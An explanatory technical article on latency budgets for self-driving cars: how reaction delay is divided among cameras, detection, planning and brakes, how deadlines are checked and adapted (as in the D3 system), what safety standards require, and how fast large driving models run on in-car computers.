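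The Sony Honda computer's average latency of 296 ms is only part of the car's reaction time, so it can't be compared directly with the 700 to 1,500 ms that Liu and colleagues give for people. Suppose the car ahead brakes just after a frame, so the first frame to show it comes 100 ms later. If the software needs three more frames (300 ms) to recognise the braking, and the brakes take 20 ms to respond, the total is 100 + 296 + 300 + 20 = 716 ms, which is similar to a quick human response. The dummy-object test in Ulm is closer to a human measurement, since its clock starts when the object appears and stops when the car reacts.

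The starting point for measuring response time can be hard to define for human drivers too. A test dummy appears in an instant, but many real hazards develop gradually, as when a car drifts towards the edge of its lane before cutting in. In its research on response timing, Waymo starts the clock when the scene begins to conflict with what the driver expected. By this measure, people have no fixed response time, because evidence of a hazard can build up quickly or slowly.

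Drivers can also act before a hazard appears. Someone who sees a ball roll out between parked cars may brake before a child follows it. If response time is measured from when the child appears, that driver's response time is negative. A self-driving car can also brake early if its software predicts that a child may follow, which gains far more time than a faster processor could save.

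## How a latency budget is set, divided and enforced

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 14 m/s had about 550 ms to start braking for a pedestrian who stepped out 20 m ahead. Engineers use a figure like this to set a latency budget, which is the largest delay they will allow, and divide it among the components.

### A budget from the pedestrian's step to the brakes

The example below measures delay from the moment the pedestrian steps out. Several of its figures come from *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022), a study of driving software at the University of California, Berkeley. The others come from different vehicles and computers or are assumptions, so the table illustrates the method and doesn't describe a real car.

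| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next frame | 33 ms | Longest wait at 30 frames a second |
| Exposure | 15 ms | Longest exposure on Zoox's cameras |
| Transfer from camera to computer | 10 ms | Assumption |
| Copying the image to five programs | 10 ms | Median in Gog and colleagues' tests |
| Detection | 20 ms | Fastest detector in the same study |
| Two more frames to confirm the pedestrian | 67 ms | Assumes three detections in a row with no misses |
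| Fusion and tracking | 10 ms | Assumption |
| Planning | 125 ms | Shortest planning time in the same study |
| Wait for the next control command | 10 ms | Longest wait at 100 commands a second |
| Vehicle network | 1 ms | Yu and colleagues' shuttles |
| Brakes start to react | 19 ms | The same shuttles |
| Brake force builds up | 100 ms | Assumes 200 ms to reach full force |
| **Total** | **420 ms** | |

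The last step counts as 100 ms because braking force that builds up steadily over 200 ms adds about as much stopping distance as 100 ms with no braking. The car travels 5.9 m in 420 ms and another 12.25 m while braking at 8 m/s², so it stops about 1.9 m before the pedestrian. At 20 m/s with the same latency budget, the car would need 33 m to stop.

The total leaves about 130 ms to spare, which an engineer could use for a better detector. A detector that takes longer than the 33 ms between pictures also lengthens the wait for the next usable picture and both confirmation steps. If it works on one picture at a time, each millisecond beyond 33 adds 4 ms to the total. The slowest detector that fits the budget therefore takes 63 ms, rather than the roughly 150 ms that simple addition would give. The most accurate detector that Gog and colleagues used takes 262 ms, which would raise the total to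 about 1,350 ms. The car could then stop only for a pedestrian at least 31 m away.

Published latencies usually cover only a few of these rows. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a study of a drone's control network, leaves out camera exposure, sensor transfer and motor response. Sony Honda's 350 ms budget runs from exposure to plan. The same span takes 190 ms here, excluding the confirmation frames.

### Adding up the limits

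If five programs each meet their time limit in 99% of cycles, up to 5% of cycles can contain a miss. At ten cycles a second, that is one every two seconds on average. If the programs always miss in the same cycles, only 1% of cycles are affected, or one every ten seconds on average. An engineer who doesn't know how often the misses coincide has to make each program meet its limit in 99.8% of cycles to ensure that at most 1% of cycles contain a miss.

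A program can miss its own limit without making the whole chain late, because another program may finish early. Suppose each of the five programs takes 50 ms on average, and its times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 ms. Each then finishes within 73 ms in 99% of cycles, and five such limits add up to 366 ms. But if the times vary independently, the whole chain finishes within 302 ms in 99% of cycles, so adding the limits reserves 64 ms that are rarely needed. Adding worst-case times reserves even more, though it is safe if the worst cases are correct.

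*Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a driving computer with a 100 ms limit. The whole chain overran much less often than the limits for individual programs implied, because slow runs rarely coincided. The strictest scheme tested stopped any program that exceeded its share, even when neighbouring parts of the chip were idle. The paper's own scheduler lets later programs use time that earlier ones leave over. In the cases with the tightest deadlines, it needed up to 32% less of the chip than a scheduler that constantly redistributes all free capacity.

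The saving depends on the five programs in the example slowing down independently, which they may not do in heavy traffic. If they all slow down together, the chain needs the full 366 ms. Engineers should therefore measure the combined delay in heavy traffic before they rely on the saving.

The 100 ms limit, which *Alpamayo-R1* also uses, is mostly a convention, since no single traffic situation requires it. In the pedestrian example, the car would have about 310 ms in total for image copying, detection, fusion, planning and control, as long as detection kept up with the camera. The shortest limit in Liu and colleagues' simulated situations was 160 ms.

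### Proven bounds and measured percentiles

An engineer can justify each limit in the budget with a mathematical bound or with measurements. A bound covers rare combinations of timers and processor load that a test drive might never produce, but it is only as reliable as its inputs, which include the longest time each program can take.

That time is hard to find for driving software because computing time varies with the scene and with competition for memory, and graphics-processor makers don't always publish how their chips schedule work. Gog and colleagues analysed recordings from Apollo cars and found that the traffic-light detector's running time varied with the choice of camera and the number of lights. The 99th percentile of perception time was 3.3 times the average. Prediction takes longer at higher speeds because the software has to look further ahead.

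Casini and colleagues had to develop new methods to calculate delay bounds for the ROS 2 middleware, because its scheduler matched no algorithm that researchers had previously analysed.

Measured percentiles avoid these problems and show how the software behaves on the actual hardware. They also show how much its run time varies, which a median does not. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed robot-arm models on the Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots. One model took between 76 and 79 ms in the middle 90% of its runs, while another had a median of 250 ms and a 95th percentile of 360 ms.

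A latency percentile is valid only for conditions like those in the test. At ten cycles a second, it takes about 83 hours of driving to rule out, with 95% confidence, delays that affect one cycle in a million, and longer if slow cycles come in groups.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car needs only a limit on the probability of a late result, because a separate backup can stop the car. They say the hardware needed to prevent every late result would be better used to handle unusual scenes. This seems reasonable for detection and planning, but it makes a proven limit on delay more important for the backup, which has to work when everything else is late.

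Simple programs can be made to run at very regular intervals. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the Technical University of Munich's race car, which reserves processor cores for control, localisation and the programs that operate the vehicle. On the track, the interval between commands never differed from its target by more than 0.57 ms.

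### Catching old data on the road

The car also needs software that detects a late cycle and has a safe response ready. The simplest check compares a message's capture time with the current time. If the planner accepts data up to 250 ms old and receives an object list based on a picture taken 300 ms ago, it rejects the list. A check that only confirms that messages arrive regularly would miss a program that resends an outdated list every 100 ms.

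A watchdog catches programs that fall silent. On the Munich car, every program checks its inputs for gaps and invalid data, then reports its own condition. A program that can no longer produce useful results reports itself as "stale" and stops sending. If it crashes before it can report, the watchdog marks it as stale. Another program reads these reports every 20 ms and chooses a response:

| Response | Typical cause | What the car does |
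|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Lost contact with the base station | Slows to a halt with its remaining software running |
| Emergency stop | No valid new trajectory | Follows a stored trajectory with maximum braking |
| Hard emergency | Control or localisation fails | Applies a preset brake pressure and steers straight |

The planner calculates an emergency trajectory alongside each normal one, and the controller keeps the latest valid emergency trajectory. If the planner crashes, the car can still stop along a sensible path. But the controller accepts no new trajectories during an emergency stop, so the car can't avoid anyone who moves in front of it.

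The car used the last response during a test in Abu Dhabi, when the software that reads the satellite and motion sensors crashed. The localisation software flagged its output as stale, the controller did the same, and the car braked. A programming error delayed the response by one cycle. Sagmeister and colleagues estimate that the brakes would otherwise have come on about 20 ms after the first failure. At 75 m/s, the speed the software is designed for, the car travels 1.5 m in each 20 ms cycle.

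Hard braking in a straight line is easier to justify on a closed track than on a public road, where another car may be close behind. Driving more slowly is a milder response to long delays. A car that responds in 420 ms and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 20 m from 14.8 m/s. If the response time rises to one second, the car has to slow to 11.6 m/s to stop in the same distance. A check such as Zhuyi could supply the tolerable delay for each situation, as long as the car has detected the road user.

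### D3 and deadlines that change with the traffic

D3, short for "dynamic deadline-driven", changes the budget during the drive. Gog and colleagues implemented it in open-source software called ERDOS and tested it with their own driving software, Pylot.

A test with a replica of a pedestrian shows why deadlines need to change. The replica walks out in front of a car that can use either a slow or a fast detector. The slow detector recognises it from 72 m away and the fast one from only 40 m. At 17 m/s, the car needs 43 m to stop with the fast detector, which is more than that detector's 40 m range, so it has to use the slow one. At 7 m/s, it needs 7.7 m with the fast detector and 11.1 m with the slow one. If the replica steps out 10 m ahead at that speed, the car can stop in time only with the fast detector.

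A slower detector therefore helps if its extra range exceeds the distance the car travels in the extra time the detector takes. Here the extra range is 32 m, and the car travels about 8.5 m in the extra time at 17 m/s. The longer range gives no advantage when the pedestrian steps out from behind something close by.

D3 works as follows:

1. A policy program uses the car's speed and the paths of nearby road users to set a deadline for the whole chain.
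2. It divides this deadline among the programs.
3. Each program chooses a method that fits its share. The detector can switch to a smaller network, and the planner can keep improving its route until time runs out.
4. If a program still misses its deadline, ERDOS starts a substitute about 0.1 ms later. The planner's substitute might be the previous route, adjusted for the car's new position.
5. Later programs learn about the miss. They can work faster or start with incomplete data.

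In one example, the planner starts without the traffic-light data if it is more than 30 ms late. That keeps the plan on time, but the planner then has to make a safe assumption about the light.

The researchers compared four ways of running Pylot over 50 km of difficult simulated driving. To limit the computing time, they let only the detector adapt to the deadline. Exploring all the options still took 100 days of simulation.

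| How the programs run | Collisions |
|---|---|
| On fixed timers based on worst-case times | 78 |
| Whenever their input arrives | 36 |
| With the best fixed deadline | 34 |
| With changing deadlines | 25 |

Gog and colleagues report 68% fewer collisions in the last row than in the first. Most of that improvement came from abandoning the fixed timers. Changing the deadlines reduced collisions from 34 with the best fixed deadline to 25, a 26% drop, but the counts are small enough that some of the difference could be chance. Independent evaluators reproduced the results on the researchers' machine, according to sysartifacts' *D3* page, but this doesn't show whether they apply to other software or real roads.

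Two scenarios give clearer evidence. In one, a person walks out from behind a truck, and in the other, the car has to stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam. The table shows the car's speed on impact, with zero meaning no collision.

| Deadline | Person behind truck, driving at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, driving at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 m/s |
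| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Changing | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline worked in both scenarios. The shortest failed even with the pedestrian, because its detector did not recognise the person until 12 m away, rather than 20 m. At 13 m/s, though, every version hit the pedestrian, and the impact was faster with the changing deadline (8.7 m/s) than with the fixed 200 ms deadline (7.4 m/s).

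Pylot missed its overall deadline in 0.6% of cycles when it had no substitutes for late results. With substitutes, it never missed the deadline, but its output was sometimes an adjusted version of an older plan.

D3 has to keep several detectors in memory. Weng and Yun avoid this with a single network that processes images at two sizes and stores a small set of separate values for each. In their simulations, the network switched to full-size images within 5 m of a traffic light and back to smaller ones after 15 m. With delays of 100 ms for full-size images and 50 ms for small ones, this cut red-light violations from 42 to 15 compared with using small images throughout. The simulator supplied the lights' locations, so a real car would need a map or another way to decide when to switch.

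### What the rules require

Safety standards divide the problem by cause, and ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a computer that crashes. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism activates. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s through a bend with a radius of 500 m when a fault makes it steer straight ahead. The lane curves away from the car with an acceleration of speed² ÷ radius, or 1.25 m/s². If the wheels are 0.5 m from the lane marking, they reach it after about 0.9 seconds, which is the fault-tolerant time interval.

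The backup can't use all of that time, because the car keeps drifting outwards while the backup steers it back. If the backup slows the drift at 1 m/s², it has to act within about 600 ms. With a watchdog that takes 100 ms and a backup that needs another 200 ms to start steering, the car would drift 13 cm. If the two took 700 ms, the car would cross the line by about 20 cm, even though the backup started correcting its path before the time ran out.

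ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault. NVIDIA's 2025 *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* gives the example of a perception system that fails to detect a pedestrian even though every part works as designed. A computer that always takes 900 ms by design would also fall under this standard if that is too slow for the road. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

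IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that safety models should include about other road users' behavior, including their response times, but does not specify the values.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a figure of 0.35 seconds in its cut-in requirement and normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, as drafted in early 2026, relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the car is safe.

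| Document | Does it give a time? |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No general figure; the manufacturer works out an interval for each hazard |
| ISO 21448 | No; the manufacturer justifies the remaining risk |
| IEEE 2846 | It names response time as an assumption but leaves the value open |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, for certain manoeuvres and for handing over to the driver |
| Broader UN regulation, as drafted | Mainly leaves it to the safety case |

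None of these sets one latency limit for every driving computer, which is reasonable because the tolerable delay varies so much with speed and distance. An inspector therefore has to check the manufacturer's reasoning as well as its measurements.

### Large driving models

Large networks that plan from camera images, some of which also reason in language, are now the hardest to fit within a latency budget. Their speed depends heavily on the computer that runs them. *Trailblazer-F* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that produce a trajectory by refining random numbers in ten steps. On a server graphics card, the models took 460 ms and about 1 second. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin mounted in a vehicle, they took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds.

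Hu and colleagues made both models faster by adding a small network that guesses the later steps. The large model then checks several guesses at once and keeps those close enough to its own answer, on average about seven of the ten. This cut the times on the vehicle's computer to 0.87 and 3.7 seconds with almost no change in planning scores. Using the small network alone on the server card cut the first model's time to 74 ms, but lowered the planning score from 86 to 34 out of 100.

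The faster versions also varied more in latency. Over ten runs on the vehicle's computer, the standard deviation rose from 49 to 149 ms for the first model and from 262 to 778 ms for the second, probably because the number of accepted guesses varied. An engineer who budgets for slow cycles would therefore gain less than the average improvement.

Large models can be much faster if their designers plan for the car's computer from the start. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a model that takes 83 ms on a real vehicle, only slightly more than the 74 ms on a data-centre processor. It generates a single trajectory in one pass, because generating and scoring many would be hard in real time on a car's computer.

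In the pedestrian example, suppose one network replaces detection, fusion and planning, and responds to the first picture that shows the pedestrian. The total delay is then 165 ms for the other steps plus twice the network's processing time, counted once for the wait until the network accepts a new picture and once for processing it.

| Model and computer | Time per plan | Response time | Distance needed to stop from 14 m/s |
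|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUstus, test vehicle | 83 ms | 331 ms | 17 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive, workstation card | 151 ms | 467 ms | 19 m |
| Hu and colleagues' first model, faster version, Orin | 870 ms | 1.9 seconds | 39 m |
| The same model, original version, Orin | 1,710 ms | 3.6 seconds | 62 m |
| Their second model, faster version, Orin | 3,733 ms | 7.6 seconds | 119 m |

Only the first two would stop within 20 m. The limit for this design is about 190 ms per plan, and the second model meets it on a workstation graphics card. That model is fast partly because it reuses work from earlier frames. Li and colleagues found that this reuse at first raised the average error of the planned path by about 0.3 m. Extra training removed nearly all of the added error.

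More computing time doesn't guarantee better driving. *MindDrive* (2025) reports a simulated driving score of 78.0 for its own model at 540 ms per decision, and 77.7 for a model called ORION at 1,106 ms. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives 443 ms for MindDrive and 521 ms for ORION before its improvements, so the choice of set-up changed ORION's time by about a factor of two. The improvements cut the times to 306 ms for MindDrive and 408 ms for ORION.

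### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Engineers can keep a slow model's delay out of the latency budget for emergencies by having a faster model make the immediate driving decisions. *AutoMoT* (2026) describes a model that reasons about the scene at a low rate and reuses that reasoning for several driving decisions. Each decision then takes 37 ms, instead of the 117 ms it takes when the model updates its reasoning every time. The 37 ms covers the delay added by the decision, but the reasoning it reuses can be much older.

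In *Patronus* (2026), a model with 10 billion parameters takes 8 to 24 seconds to reason about the scene on a consumer graphics card that it shares with the simulator. It runs in the background while the simulated car reuses the model's latest output, and the software doesn't check how old that output is. A real car travelling at 14 m/s would cover 112 to 336 m before the model finished.

A slow model's output can still be useful when it is old, depending on what it describes. "Roadworks have closed the left lane" probably stays true for minutes, while "the pedestrian is waiting at the kerb" may be wrong within half a second. A system that pairs a fast model with a slow one therefore needs two kinds of limit. The fast model has to fit the emergency budget without relying on the slow one, even to detect new hazards, and each statement from the slow model needs an expiry time that suits its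 content. If the roadworks statement expires after 30 seconds and the pedestrian statement after 300 ms, the car can use what a model that takes 8 seconds reports about the roadworks, but should ignore what it reports about the pedestrian.
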